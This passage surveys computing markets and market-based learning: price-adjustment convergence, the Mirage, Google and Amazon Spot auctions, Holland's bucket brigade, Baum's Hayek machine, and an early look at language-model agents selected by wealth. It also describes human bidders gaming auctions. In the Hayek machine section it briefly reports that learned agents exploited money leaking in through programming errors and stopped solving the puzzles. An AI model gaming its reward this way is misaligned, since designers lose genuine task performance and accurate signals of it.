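In *The WALRAS Algorithm* (1995), Cheng and Wellman prove that the method converges if all goods are gross substitutes, meaning that a rise in one good's price never reduces total demand for another. Their proof also requires agents to prefer mixtures of goods to extremes, so that demand changes smoothly. The result holds even if agents bid at different times and use old prices, which is important for a system spread over many machines.

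Many computing resources are complements, which means that a higher price for one can reduce demand for both. A program that cannot get enough memory, for example, has little use for processor time. Spawn avoided the problem of pricing complements by selling only processor time.

Prices can settle even when goods are complements. In Wellman's transport network, a higher price from location 3 to location 4 also reduces traffic from 2 to 3, yet WALRAS found the best plan. Cheng and Wellman randomly generated economies of five goods and varied how strongly consumers wanted the goods together. Every economy with weak complements reached equilibrium, but few with strong ones did. Nine had not settled after 5,000 bidding cycles. Others settled at prices where supply did not equal demand, an error that a system would miss if it only checked whether prices had stopped moving.

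*Some Examples of Global Instability of the Competitive Equilibrium* (Scarf, 1960) gives a classic example of how price adjustment can fail to reach equilibrium. Three consumers each own one unit of a different good. Each wants equal amounts of that good and the next one, and the third consumer wants goods 3 and 1. Supply equals demand when all three prices are the same.

Now suppose good 1 costs 2 and the others cost 1. Good 1 is too expensive, but its price does not fall because demand for it equals supply. The high price makes its owner rich enough to buy two-thirds of a unit, and the third consumer buys the remaining third. There is a shortage of good 2 and a surplus of good 3, so the auctioneer changes those prices instead. If prices adjust continuously, they circle the equilibrium forever, and if they adjust in steps, they spiral away from it.

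This can happen with human traders too. *Global instability in experimental general equilibrium* (2004) reports laboratory markets in which people traded in an economy like Scarf's, and average prices circled in the direction his model predicts.

Better adjustment rules can solve some of these problems. Goktas, Chura and colleagues (2025), in *Tractable General Equilibrium*, use a rule that tries out a price change, measures the shortages and surpluses it would cause, and uses them to adjust the original prices. They prove that this rule reaches equilibrium in Scarf's economy. It also converged in experiments with up to 1,000 consumers and 1,000 goods. However, they first had to search for a suitable step size, and their most general guarantee depends on a condition that is hard to check in advance.

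Prices can also fail to settle when goods are very close substitutes. If a buyer considers two machines equally good, a tiny price difference can move all of its demand from one to the other. *Accelerated Price Adjustment for Fisher Markets with Exact Recovery of Competitive Equilibrium* (2025) notes that when buyers have preferences like this, standard methods can find approximate equilibrium prices but can fail to reach exact ones. Wellman's middlemen had a similar problem, because any profit would have made them try to trade without limit, so he had them change their activity gradually.

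In markets where agents are paid to do unwanted work, the standard rule for adjusting payments can move them further and further from equilibrium. *Fully Distributed Tâtonnement for Chores Markets* (2026) describes such cases and proves that, in the class of markets it studies, payments converge if each one changes by a percentage that depends on the imbalance between supply and demand. The total of all payments then stays fixed, which prevents them from diverging.

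Increasing returns, where the average cost falls as output grows, can leave a market with no equilibrium for an adjustment rule to find. Suppose it costs 100 credits to load a program and 1 credit to answer each query. If the price per query is 1 credit or less, the owner loses money and will not run the program. At any higher price, an owner that takes the price as given wants to answer unlimited queries, because enough of them will always cover the loading cost. If users want 50 queries, no price makes the owner offer exactly 50.

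Taking prices as given is a strong assumption. Each of Wellman's carriers was the only seller on its link, so a carrier that understood its position could have earned more by restricting supply. Wellman suggested using many small agents, letting new ones enter freely, or hiding the market's structure from the agents. A designer who writes all the agents can program them not to exploit their position, but this does not work when the agents belong to different owners.

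Wellman's carriers also knew exactly what each unit would cost, because he had given them the formula. Fradkin and Krishnan point out that market-oriented programming depends on such accurate knowledge, which language models often lack.

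## Auctions for shared computers with real users

The bidders in Spawn and WALRAS were the researchers' own test programs. Real users have deadlines and rivals, and they can look for loopholes.

Ivan Sutherland's *A Futures Market in Computer Time* (1968) describes an auction for time on a PDP-1 that Harvard researchers shared. Users bid for future hours in an artificial currency called yen, and those with more important projects had more of it. Yen committed to one hour could not be bid on another, but it returned to the user once the hour had passed, so users could not save up for a busy week or run out for long.

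This avoided a problem with monthly allowances, which can cause computer use to rise and fall with the budget cycle. The price of an hour still depended on demand, so a user with few yen could get time when demand was low. The drawback was that users who stayed away during a busy month gained no extra claim to computer time the next month.

Interest in such schemes soon faded. In *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems* (2005), Shneidman, Ng and colleagues blame the schemes' complexity, which brought little benefit when most shared machines had a single owner and cooperative users. They thought markets would better suit the research networks of their day, which had many owners and too little capacity. Most of them were also working on one such market, Mirage.

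### Mirage

*Mirage* (Chun, Buonadonna and colleagues, 2005) describes an auction for 148 small wireless sensors on the ceiling of an Intel laboratory in Berkeley. Researchers used the sensors to test networking software, and before conference deadlines many of them wanted every sensor of one type at once. The laboratory originally used a first-come, first-served timetable with quotas, but from December 2004 the Mirage auction was the only way to get access.

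Users stated in each bid how many sensors they wanted and of what type, for how long (up to 32 hours), when the work could start, and the most they would pay. For example, a user might offer 99 credits for any 64 sensors that measured temperature and humidity, for four consecutive hours within the next day. This is a combinatorial auction, in which people bid for bundles of goods. It suits goods that are useful only together, because a bidder never ends up with only part of a bundle.

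Every hour, Mirage sold sensor time up to 72 hours ahead. Finding the most valuable combination of bids can take far too long, so Mirage instead ranked the bids by price per sensor-hour, went down the list and accepted each one that still fitted. Winners paid what they had bid.

Most projects started with 1,000 credits, and two local ones started with 2,000. Mirage divided the winners' payments among all the projects, so those that stayed away at busy times gained credits from those that used the system then. To prevent hoarding, it also taxed savings above the starting balance at 5% every four hours. AuYoung, Buonadonna and colleagues (2008), in *Two Auction-Based Resource Allocation Environments*, explain that they chose these rates so that an empty account would recover fully in about a week.

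In its first four months, Mirage received 322 bids and allocated 312,148 sensor-hours to 11 projects. The highest bid per sensor-hour was about 10,000 times the lowest, and prices rose steeply before deadlines. A first-come, first-served timetable does not account for such differences in urgency. The bids measured these differences imperfectly, however, because some users deliberately bid less than the time was worth to them.

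### How users gamed it

At first, everyone could see the current bids, and one user would often offer just 1 or 2 credits when nobody else was bidding. *Addressing Strategic Behavior in a Deployed Microeconomic Resource Allocator* (Ng, Buonadonna and colleagues, 2005) found that people bid once and perhaps revised their bid once, so the auction could close before the person who most needed the sensors had made a serious offer. In theory, the low bids would have done no harm if anyone who valued the time more had kept raising their bid until they won.

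A worse problem appeared when all 72 hours were full, because only one new hour then went on sale every hour. A 2-hour request could be filled as soon as two hours were free, long before there was room for a 32-hour request, so the short request won however little it offered. Users responded by asking for less time, until winning bids were for just 2 hours, which may have been too short for some experiments.

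In late March 2005, the Mirage team hid the current bids and extended the window to 104 hours, but still required jobs to start within 72 hours. Even a job that started at the latest permitted time now had 32 hours available, so long and short jobs could compete for the same starting time.

Within days, the user who had exploited the window found another loophole. It involved these four bids for the same 97 sensors:

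| Bidder | Sensors | Hours | Bid (credits) | Credits per sensor-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival | 97 | 32 | 1,590 | 0.51 |
| User | 40 | 4 | 130 | 0.81 |
| User | 24 | 4 | 5 | 0.05 |
| User | 33 | 4 | 1 | 0.01 |

The 40-sensor bid ranked first and won. The rival's bid needed all 97 sensors, so it could no longer be filled, and the user's two tiny bids took the remaining 57. The user got every sensor for four hours for 136 credits, or 0.35 per sensor-hour, although the rival had offered 0.51. The trick worked because Mirage published past winning bids, so the user could see that everyone else was asking for all 97.

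Ng and colleagues suggested limiting each user to one bid at a time, charging a fee for revisions, and replacing the ranking shortcut with software that searches for better combinations. These changes would make manipulation harder, but honest bidding still would not be the best strategy. An extension of Vickrey's second-price rule to bundles makes honest bidding best within a single auction, but not across repeated ones, and calculating the winners and payments can take too long. Nobody then knew how to design a repeated auction for bundles that avoided both problems.

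Mirage was still running in early 2008. AuYoung and colleagues thought it probably served users better than an ordinary scheduler would have, but they couldn't measure the difference. The records left out requests people never submitted because of the auction, and people might have asked for different things under another system. The auction was also less convenient, since about 10% of bids were too urgent to be held an hour for the next round.

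The same group ran a similar auction, Bellagio, on PlanetLab, a worldwide network of research computers. Bellagio opened to users in February 2005, attracted 23 bids and closed that summer. PlanetLab users already had a free share of every machine, and winning an auction could at most triple their share of processor time. Many experiments were short of memory or disk space, so extra processor time was of little use. PlanetLab continued with a reservation service, and AuYoung and colleagues later noted that shortages no longer seemed severe. Mirage's users put up with bidding at least partly because they had no other way to get the sensors.

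### Google's internal market

Google's experiment involved much larger purchases. Stokely and colleagues (2009) describe auctions in which engineering teams used "budget dollars" to trade long-term quotas of processors, memory and disk space. Each quota applied to a particular cluster, a group of machines in one location. Google had previously charged fixed prices.

A team could list several bundles that suited it equally well, such as the same resources in any of three clusters, and state the most it would pay. A program then ran a "clock auction", a form of tâtonnement in which prices start low and only rise. At each step the program worked out which bundle each team would choose, and it stopped when there were no shortages. All winners paid the same unit price for a given resource in a given cluster.

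The calculation took a few minutes with about 100 bidders and 100 kinds of resource. It always finishes if each team only buys or only sells, but in rare cases it can run forever if some teams do both. It finds an outcome without shortages, but not necessarily the most valuable one.

Google chose the starting prices to steer teams away from crowded clusters. It multiplied the cost of each resource by a number that depended on how heavily teams were using it. One of the formulas was

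*starting price* = *cost* × e^(2(*x* − 0.5)),

where *x* measures use on a scale from 0 to 1. A heavily used resource with *x* = 0.9 would start at 2.2 times its cost, and a lightly used one with *x* = 0.2 at 0.55 times.

Google held six auctions over several months. Teams mostly bought in quieter clusters and sold in busy ones. Some large teams sold their quotas in the most expensive clusters and moved elsewhere. Others paid a large premium to keep growing where they were, because moving would have meant rebuilding their software.

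This is better evidence for Hayek's argument than the Spawn experiments were. Each team knew roughly how hard it would be to move, while the company's planners did not. Prices gave the teams that could move easily a reason to go first, and nobody had to investigate every team's software.

The experiment does not show that Google needed an auction to achieve this. The starting prices already made crowded clusters expensive, so publishing them as a price list might have led many of the same teams to move. Stokely and colleagues acknowledge that with few bidders their market becomes such a list. They report significant improvements in machine use but give no overall before-and-after figures.

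Teams also learned to exploit the market. Some sellers set very low asking prices, trusting competition to give them a fair price, and some buyers bid very low in the hope that nobody else wanted the capacity. As prices in different clusters moved apart, teams found more ways to profit from one auction to the next. Google responded by redesigning its budgeting process to discourage hoarding and inflated requests.

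### Amazon's Spot market

Amazon opened its Spot market to the public in December 2009. The market sold spare capacity in EC2, Amazon's server-rental service, at a discount. In return, Amazon could take a machine back at short notice.

Customers of Amazon's EC2 Spot service originally bid the most they would pay per hour for a machine. The Spot price was the highest bid that Amazon could not fill, and every customer with a machine paid that price, according to Chelupati and Pary in *New Amazon EC2 Spot pricing model*. If Amazon had three spare machines and received bids of 10, 8, 6 and 4 cents, the top three bidders would each pay 4 cents. If Amazon then needed one machine back, the 6-cent bidder would lose its machine and the other two would start paying 6 cents. This pricing rule extends Vickrey's second-price rule to several identical items.

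But early prices did not look like the result of such an auction. In *Deconstructing Amazon EC2 Spot Instance Pricing*, Agmon Ben-Yehuda, Ben-Yehuda and colleagues (2013) studied 64 price histories from 2010, covering eight types of machine, four regions and two operating systems. For each possible bid, they calculated the share of the time it would have been high enough to get a machine. This share rose linearly with the bid across a narrow band of prices, and a bid just above the band was usually enough almost all the time. Measured as a fraction of Amazon's regular prices, the bands matched in three of the four regions. Customers bidding independently in California, Ireland and Singapore would be very unlikely to produce the same pattern.

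A simple formula did reproduce it. Each change in price was −0.7 times the previous change plus random noise, with the price kept between a floor and a ceiling. Agmon Ben-Yehuda and colleagues concluded that Amazon was probably randomly varying a hidden reserve price, the minimum it would accept. Actual prices rose above the ceiling only about 2% of the time, and the researchers believed that customers' bids hardly ever set the price the rest of the time.

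Amazon did not disclose its method, so this remains an inference, though a strong one. The auction could still have been real, because sellers often set reserve prices, and when there are more spare machines than customers, the reserve determines what everyone pays. Agmon Ben-Yehuda and colleagues suspected that this was usually the case. If so, the early Spot prices show very little about what computing was worth to customers, although some researchers had used them to estimate it.

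The rules also let customers bid strategically. In early 2010 price changes followed a partly predictable timetable, and Amazon did not charge for the last part-hour when a price rise ended a rental. A customer who bid exactly the current price 31 minutes after a change had about a 25% chance of losing the machine within the hour, and in that case would have received an average of 45 minutes of free computing. Amazon later made the timing much less predictable.

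Very high bids caused a more visible problem. Customers paid the Spot price rather than their own bid, so bidding far above it seemed an inexpensive way to avoid losing a machine. Data Center Knowledge's *Price Spikes Impact Amazon Spot Cloud Market* describes a customer who placed several bids of $999.99. When a surge in demand used up the spare machines, the price jumped to $999.99. Vickrey's argument for honest bidding applies to someone who wants a single item. When a customer bids for several machines, one of its losing bids may set the price it pays for the ones it wins.

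### The end of bidding at Amazon

In November 2017 Amazon stopped using bids to set prices. *Amazon EC2 Update*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, announced that prices would instead change gradually with longer-term supply and demand. Customers could still set a maximum price, but could no longer take a machine from another customer by outbidding them. Chelupati and Pary explain that some customers had put time and effort into studying past prices to decide how much to bid.

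*Deconstructing the 2017 Changes to AWS Spot Market Pricing* (Baughman, Caton and colleagues, 2019) compared prices before and after the switch. The standard deviation fell from 87.9% to 7.9% of the average price, and each price lasted about 85 times as long. In the paper's simulations, the new system was generally much cheaper for jobs lasting up to a month, but the old one was cheaper for jobs of less than an hour, which could use brief dips in price. The simulations assumed that customers lost machines only when the price exceeded their maximum, which is no longer the case.

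Customers also lost a way to show that their work was urgent. Under the old rules, someone who needed to avoid interruptions could bid well above the usual price. Now Amazon may take back a machine no matter how much its user is willing to pay. The change may still have been worthwhile for most customers, since Chelupati and Pary reported that interruptions had averaged less than 5% over the previous 30 days.

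Spot pricing still works this way. Amazon sets a separate price for each type of machine in each data-centre zone and adjusts it gradually, according to *Spot Instances* in the AWS user guide. *Amazon EC2 Spot Instances Pricing* advertises discounts of up to 90%. Microsoft's and Google's clouds also set their own prices for spare capacity, according to Rackspace's *History of Spot Instances*, which promotes a competing service.

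Amazon also sets the price when it sells reservations that guarantee access to scarce AI chips. In June 2026 it announced an increase of about 20% for these reservations, the second increase that year, according to Converge Digest's *AWS Raises EC2 Prices by About 20% for AI GPU Reservations* (2026). Amazon revises the prices periodically in response to supply and demand, and customers pay the current rate when they book.

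### Which obstacles remain

In 2005, Shneidman and colleagues argued that the main obstacles to computing markets lay outside the details of auction design. That spring, however, Mirage's users were finding loopholes in the details of its auction. Still, several of the obstacles they listed were real, and later systems removed some of them.

One difficulty was dividing a computer into parts worth selling, since a program needs both memory and processor time, and one user's program can slow down another's. Cloud companies largely solved this with virtual machines, which behave like separate computers and come with fixed amounts of processing power and memory. Google's market addressed it by converting a team's request for a service, such as file storage, into the processors, memory and disk space that service required.

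Money was another obstacle. Artificial currencies can pile up in idle accounts, run out for heavy users, or lose value as new users join with fresh credit. Shneidman and colleagues suggested using real money, which is what Amazon did, but they expected researchers to dislike losing machines to better-funded colleagues. Organisations that use artificial money still have to manage it. For example, Mirage needed a savings tax, and Google had to change its budgeting.

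Buyers also had to predict their needs. Amazon made this easier by renting machines by the hour, with no need to book. Teams that buy long-term quotas and customers who reserve AI chips still have to forecast.

Putting a value on computing time remains difficult. Shneidman and colleagues asked what four hours of processor time would be worth to a researcher a week before a major deadline. At Google, the median gap between winning bids and final prices fell from 0.92% to 0.09% over three auctions. Teams may have been getting better at valuing resources, or they may have been copying the provisional prices Google displayed during bidding. Amazon avoided the problem by no longer requiring customers to name a price.

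The hardest obstacle to remove is the need to decide who should get priority. An auction favours whoever will pay most, which is a clear enough rule for a company selling spare machines. When the money is artificial, the result also depends on how much of it each user is given. Harvard gave more yen to important projects, Mirage gave two local projects twice the usual balance, and Google gave each team a budget. In all three cases, somebody had to judge priorities before the bidding began.

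## The Hayek machine and learning by payment between agents

In another family of designs, agents earn money from each other instead of receiving a budget from an administrator, and their earnings determine which agents survive. The payments handle credit assignment, the problem of working out which steps led to a reward.

These designs belong to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In most methods, one central algorithm assigns credit, using the rewards to adjust the whole program. When agents pay each other, no part of the system has to process the whole series of actions, because each agent's balance depends only on what it paid and received.

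### The bucket brigade

The computer scientist John Holland introduced the payment rule in 1980. His programs, called classifier systems, consist of many simple IF–THEN rules. Bull (2014), in *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems*, describes how an earlier version kept a list of every rule it had used since the last reward and adjusted them all when the next one arrived. Holland replaced the list with payments. Each rule has a balance, called its strength, and bids

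*bid* = β × *specificity* × *strength*,

where β is a constant between 0 and 1, and specificity is higher for rules that apply to fewer situations. The rules that win the right to act pay their bids to the rules that acted one step earlier. Rules that act last receive the reward. Holland called this the bucket brigade, after the lines of people who pass buckets of water towards a fire.

Suppose agents A, B and C act in that order. They bid 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the final reward is 1.

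| Agent | Pays | Receives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.5 from B | 0.3 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.8 from C | 0.3 |
| C | 0.8 | 1 from the environment | 0.2 |

A and B both profit, although neither receives any of the reward directly. The profits add up to 0.8, which is the reward minus the 0.2 that A paid to start.

It takes several episodes for credit to reach A. Suppose all three agents start with nothing, always act in the same order, and always bid half their balance. Their bids then change as follows:

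| Episode | A bids | B bids | C bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| 11 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Only C earns anything in the first episode. In the second, C pays B 0.5, and in the third, B pays A 0.25. All the bids approach 1, because each agent's action leads to a reward of 1. Profits shrink to zero, since every agent ends up paying about as much as it receives. Longer chains take longer to learn. With 100 agents, the first agent would not bid half the reward until episode 200.

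The bucket brigade closely resembles temporal-difference learning, a standard method that moves each prediction of future reward towards the prediction made one step later. One difference, according to *Evolutionary Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning* (2011), is that the bucket brigade credits the rules whose messages triggered the next rule, while temporal-difference learning credits whatever came just before, whether or not it was the cause.

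### Why long chains collapsed

*Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) reports that classifier systems rarely sustained chains of more than a few rules. One reason was that several rules could be active at once and share the reward. Suppose four rules share a reward of 1 and get 0.25 each. If a fifth rule joins and lowers the reward to 0.9, each rule gets 0.18, so the fifth rule profits even though it has reduced the total reward.

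Holland's rules also did not guarantee that the total amount of money stayed constant apart from outside rewards. Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2001) note in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* that money could appear from nothing and cause inflation. A rule's strength then no longer measures its contribution.

Bids also caused trouble for programmers. Giving an urgent rule a high bid so that it acts first is a natural choice, but it can eventually bankrupt the rule. A rule that bids 0.9 and is followed by one that bids 0.6 loses 0.3 each time. Chains are stable only if bids tend to rise along them, which excludes many sensible programs.

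The original bucket brigade also did not favor short solutions, since a thirty-step route to a reward could support the same bids as a three-step route. Stewart Wilson, who developed several simpler classifier systems, later fixed this by reducing each payment slightly as it passed backward. If each payment shrinks by 10%, the opening bid settles at 81% of the reward on the three-step route and about 5% on the thirty-step route.

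### Baum's two repairs

Eric Baum, a researcher at NEC, concluded that these economies lacked secure property and money that nobody can create, both of which Miller and Drexler had asked for in software markets. Jürgen Schmidhuber had already built conservation of money into a design in 1987. Baum combined conservation of money with strict ownership in the Hayek machine, named after the economist Friedrich Hayek. *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (Baum, 1996) first described the machine, and Baum and Igor Durdanovic then developed several versions.

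In the Hayek machine, one agent at a time owns the whole "world", meaning the problem in its current state. Only the owner may change the world, collect a reward from it or sell it. Before each sale, every agent runs its own program on a simulated copy of the world and estimates the value of the result. It bids that estimate, or all its money if it has less. The highest bidder pays its bid to the current owner and carries out its actions on the world itself. An owner that doesn't want to sell can outbid everyone at no cost, because it pays itself.

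Each payment goes to another agent, so trading cannot create money. The damaging fifth rule would no longer profit. If it bought the world for 0.8 and left it in a state worth only 0.7 to the next buyer, it would lose 0.1. Other agents might overpay for the damaged world, but they would lose money and eventually disappear. Baum and Durdanovic argue that once such agents are gone, a newcomer can make money only by increasing what the whole system earns.

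The same accounts control which agents enter and leave. The machine starts with one hand-written agent, Seed, that creates random programs. After one of them earns a reward, every new agent needs starting capital equal to the largest reward so far. An agent with more than ten times that amount creates a child, a slightly altered copy of itself, and gives it this capital. In return, the parent receives a tenth of the child's profits and a small fixed payment. Each agent also pays a tiny tax on its computation. If an agent's wealth falls below its starting capital, the machine removes it and returns its remaining money to its parent.

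### Two hundred blocks

Baum and Durdanovic tested the machine mainly on Blocks World, a puzzle about stacking coloured blocks. One stack shows a pattern of *n* blocks, and the program must copy it on another stack by moving blocks one at a time between three stacks. The program receives a reward of *n* if it announces that it has finished and the copy is correct, and nothing otherwise. With three colours there are about 10⁹⁵ possible patterns of 200 blocks, so a program cannot learn them one by one.

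Training began with single blocks and moved to larger puzzles as the agents improved. In the main experiments, agents could use a hand-written function, NumCorrect, that counts how many blocks are already correct. After a few hundred thousand puzzles, the machine solved 100-block puzzles almost every time. The best run solved nearly 90% of 200-block puzzles after about a week of training on a 450 MHz computer.

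The population had divided into three kinds of agent. A few "cleaners" removed wrong blocks from the copy. About a thousand "stackers" each tried a different way to add correct blocks. They bid more when more blocks would be correct afterwards, so the stacker that made the most progress won. When the copy was complete, a "closer" outbid the rest and announced that it was finished. Hundreds of agents could act in turn before any reward arrived.

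Rival methods did far worse than the Hayek machine, which reached about 50 blocks without NumCorrect. A neural network trained by temporal-difference learning solved problems of up to eight blocks with NumCorrect and four without it, even though Baum and Durdanovic did not require it to announce when it was done. Genetic programming, which evolves whole programs by mutation and recombination, used the same programming language as the Hayek agents. Its best program solved 70% of three-block problems and 30% of four-block ones.

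These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the market. A Hayek agent could make tens of moves before the result had to be evaluated, while the neural network had to recognise progress after each move. Baum and Durdanovic thought the ability to make many moves between evaluations was critical. A human programmer can also easily write a short procedure that solves the puzzle at any size.

Better evidence comes from runs that broke the machine's usual rules. When the machine picked winning agents at random, with odds proportional to their bids, it never solved more than six blocks, even with NumCorrect. When outside money entered the system, sometimes through programming errors, agents learned to collect it and stopped cooperating on the puzzles. When taxes removed money too quickly, the economy collapsed into nearly random agents. These results show that the market needed both repairs, but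 not that another way of assigning credit to the same agents would have failed.

The machine had less success with other puzzles. It solved about half of a scrambled Rubik's cube and then stopped improving, because the next useful sequence of moves was too long to find by mutation. In Rush Hour, a game of sliding cars, it solved 15 of the 40 commercial puzzles over several runs, but never more than nine in one run, while genetic programming solved none.

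Baum and Durdanovic also had some agents design others and paid them a share of their creations' profits. These designers did 30% to 50% better than a control in which the machine replaced their creations with simple mutations. However, the designers used so much computation that the whole machine performed no better than the simpler version.

### Adding a memory

Baum and Durdanovic reported that a later version, Hayek4, discovered rules for solving Blocks World at any size. Kwee and colleagues rebuilt Hayek4 and found it "rather difficult to reproduce". Their system reached stacks of 30 blocks within 1,000 puzzles when they supplied five such rules by hand, but it usually stopped improving at about five blocks when it had to discover the rules itself.

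Part of the difficulty was that new agents bid slightly more than existing ones, so they always won a turn and probably disrupted chains that already worked. Kwee and colleagues also had to tune several settings carefully, whereas Baum and Durdanovic had found their earlier version fairly insensitive to such choices. The rebuilt system differed from the original in allowing each agent only one rule and paying the same reward for every puzzle size. The failure therefore doesn't disprove the original result, but it suggests that the market was fragile.

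In their new experiment, the agents shared one bit of memory, which any agent could read and some could set to 0 or 1. The task was a small maze with food in the middle and a starting point on each side. Two places in the maze looked identical to the agents, but the food lay east of one and west of the other, so an agent could not tell from its surroundings alone which way to go.

After about 1,000 attempts, the system solved the maze. Some agents made sure the bit was 0 on the left-hand route and 1 on the right-hand one, and two others used it to choose a direction. The population grew to 1,000 or more before finally shrinking to eight.

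Writing to memory does not bring anyone closer to the food, so an agent that does it can earn money only if a later agent pays for the result. The experiment shows that payments can reward this kind of preparation. But the maze was tiny, the solution included an unnecessary memory step, and Kwee and colleagues did not test another learning method on it for comparison.

### A theorem for second-price auctions

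Holland and Baum both made winners pay their own bids, which gives agents a reason to bid less than they think winning is worth. Neither proved that agents pursuing their own profits would produce the best behaviour overall. Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020) proved this in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* for a market with second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid.

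In their market, each agent can perform one action, such as moving left. The value of that action in a given state is the total reward the system can expect if the agent acts now and the best agents act at every later step. Rewards further in the future count for less, by a factor γ per step. The winner of an auction earns

*profit* = *reward now* + γ × *highest bid at the next step* − *second-highest bid now*.

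According to the theorem, it is a Nash equilibrium for every agent to bid the true value of its action, which means that no agent can gain by changing only its own bid. In this equilibrium, the highest bidder is always the agent with the best action, so the system as a whole behaves optimally.

The proof assumes that all the other agents bid truthfully, so the highest bid at the next step equals the value of the best action there. An agent's reward plus that discounted bid is therefore the value of its own action. Since truthful bidding is best in a second-price auction, the agent should bid that value.

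Agents in this market must have per-step myopia, meaning that each bids only to maximize its profit from the current auction. Otherwise, an agent might bid low now to improve its position later, which is the problem Vickrey found with repeated auctions. A designer can impose myopia on software by training each agent only on its immediate profit, but agents that belong to different companies would have no reason to accept it.

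The theorem also allows bad equilibria. Suppose winning is worth 1 to one agent and 2 to another, but the first bids 100 and the second bids 0. The first wins and pays nothing. The second could win only by paying 100 for something worth 2, so neither has a reason to change its bid, and the agent that values winning less keeps acting.

### Why every agent needs a clone

Second-price auctions create another problem when agents sell to each other. Suppose the two highest bids are 0.8 and 0.5. The winner pays 0.5, but under the profit formula the seller receives 0.8, which is 0.3 more than the winner paid. The winner could bid 5 without paying any more, and the seller would then greatly overestimate what its action was worth. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble.

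Giving the seller only the 0.5 would conserve money but undervalue its work. Duality, one of their test problems, shows the damage this can do. The system can earn 0.5 per step by alternating between two states, or 0.3 per step by staying in one of them. Only one agent has a useful action in the other state, so the second-highest bid there is zero. The agent that moves the system there receives nothing for selling that state and values the move at only 0.5. The agent that stays put can resell the current state for about 0.5, so it values its own action at about 0.8. It therefore wins every time, and the system keeps earning only 0.3 per step.

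Chang and colleagues solve this by giving every agent a clone, a second bidder with the same action. At the truthful equilibrium the two bid the same amount, so the highest and second-highest bids are equal. The buyer then pays exactly what the seller's work is worth, and money is conserved. Clones also discourage overbidding. In the main experiments an agent and its clone shared one neural network, so an agent that learned to bid too much would usually face a similarly high bid from its clone and have to pay it. In theory the bad equilibria remain, because one agent could bid 100 while everyone else, including its clone, bid 0.

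The assumption is easy to satisfy when an action is as simple as "move left", but harder when agents have skills that nobody can copy. Later work on auctions between language models does not make this assumption.

### How the cloned market performed

In the simplest experiment, four actions were worth 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Agents with clones learned bids closer to these values than agents in first-price auctions or in second-price auctions without clones, and their market chose the best action most reliably.

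Another experiment used a row of six positions with a reward of 0.8 at the far end. Without clones, none of the payment rules led to the best route. Under the bucket brigade, bids fell almost to zero because each agent tried to pay as little as possible. When sellers received the highest bid and buyers paid the second-highest, the agent that moved left outbid the one that moved right. This happened even with clones, because agents drew their bids at random from a learned range and two clones rarely bid the same amount. The best version used clones and set both payments at the second-highest bid.

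Chang and colleagues also compared the market with a conventional learner that used the same three trained skills: opening a door, walking to a green square and walking to a blue one. The market was faster at learning to reach the green square. When the reward moved to the blue square, it also adapted much faster, and its networks changed less. The comparison is fair, but the task was small and the results average only three training runs. In a final experiment, the agents rotated and shifted images of handwritten digits until an existing program could recognise them. They succeeded about 93% of the time, but this experiment had no conventional learner for comparison.

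### Why the approach stayed marginal

Neural networks became the dominant approach to machine learning, and they solve the credit-assignment problem without bidding. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) shows how close backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, can be to market pricing. If a component triples its input and each unit of output sells for 2 credits, an extra unit of input is worth 6 credits to it. Backpropagation does the same multiplication at every layer, working backward from the final result. When a designer knows the formula for every component, this calculation gives the "prices" directly, whereas bidders in an auction would have to discover them by trial and error.

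Classifier systems later moved away from markets. According to Bull, interest in Holland's design declined, then recovered after Wilson introduced a new version, XCS, in 1995. XCS, the most successful descendant of the bucket brigade, still passes credit backward, using a form of Q-learning, a relative of temporal-difference learning. But it favours rules that predict rewards accurately over rules that accumulate the most wealth. It solved several standard test problems optimally and became useful for analysing data.

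Every Hayek agent had to simulate its actions before each auction, which takes a lot of computation with a thousand agents and is impossible where nobody can predict what an action will do. Because the agents traded the whole world as a single good, only one could act at a time, and each had to value everything in it. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose dividing the world into many goods so that agents can specialise and work in parallel. This would bring back the problem of finding prices for many goods at once, which they leave to an unspecified algorithm.

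Some later researchers gave markets a smaller role. *Stochastic Market Games* (2022) uses them to allocate resources among learning agents, and explicitly not to assign credit. Payments are more useful when the agents are separate programs whose internals nobody can adjust together, because backpropagation needs access to all of them. Language models that people can use but not retrain are one example, and researchers have since revived selection by wealth with such models as the agents.

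## Economy of Minds: language-model agents selected by wealth

In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the Hayek machine with language models in place of its short programs. They wanted to know whether agents too limited to solve a task alone could learn to solve it together without a central planner.

All the agents in a population run on the same language model, which never changes during training. Each agent consists of two prompts, a fixed bid, and its wealth, which is a balance of artificial money. The wake-up prompt describes the situations in which the agent should act, and the action prompt contains the instructions for what to do.

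Qi and colleagues deliberately limited most agents. On finance questions, each of these agents could use only one tool, and on mathematics problems, each could write only a short passage at a time. The usual comparison was a "complete" agent, which could use every tool and attempt the whole task.

### One episode

An episode is one attempt at a task. Suppose the task is to find how much a company's revenue grew over two years, and the population has four agents. The agent that searches company filings bids 0.3, the one that searches the web bids 0.2, the one that reads documents bids 0.5 and the one that submits answers bids 0.7 (these bids are invented).

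The model first reads the question with each agent's wake-up prompt and replies yes or no. Both search agents wake up, but the other two don't, because there is nothing to read yet. The filings agent bids more, so it wins the auction, pays 0.3 to the system and runs its search. Next, only the reading agent wakes up. It pays 0.5 to the filings agent and extracts the figures. The answering agent then pays 0.7 to the reading agent, submits the correct answer and receives a reward of 1. The filings and reading agents have each made 0.2, and the answering agent has made 0.3.

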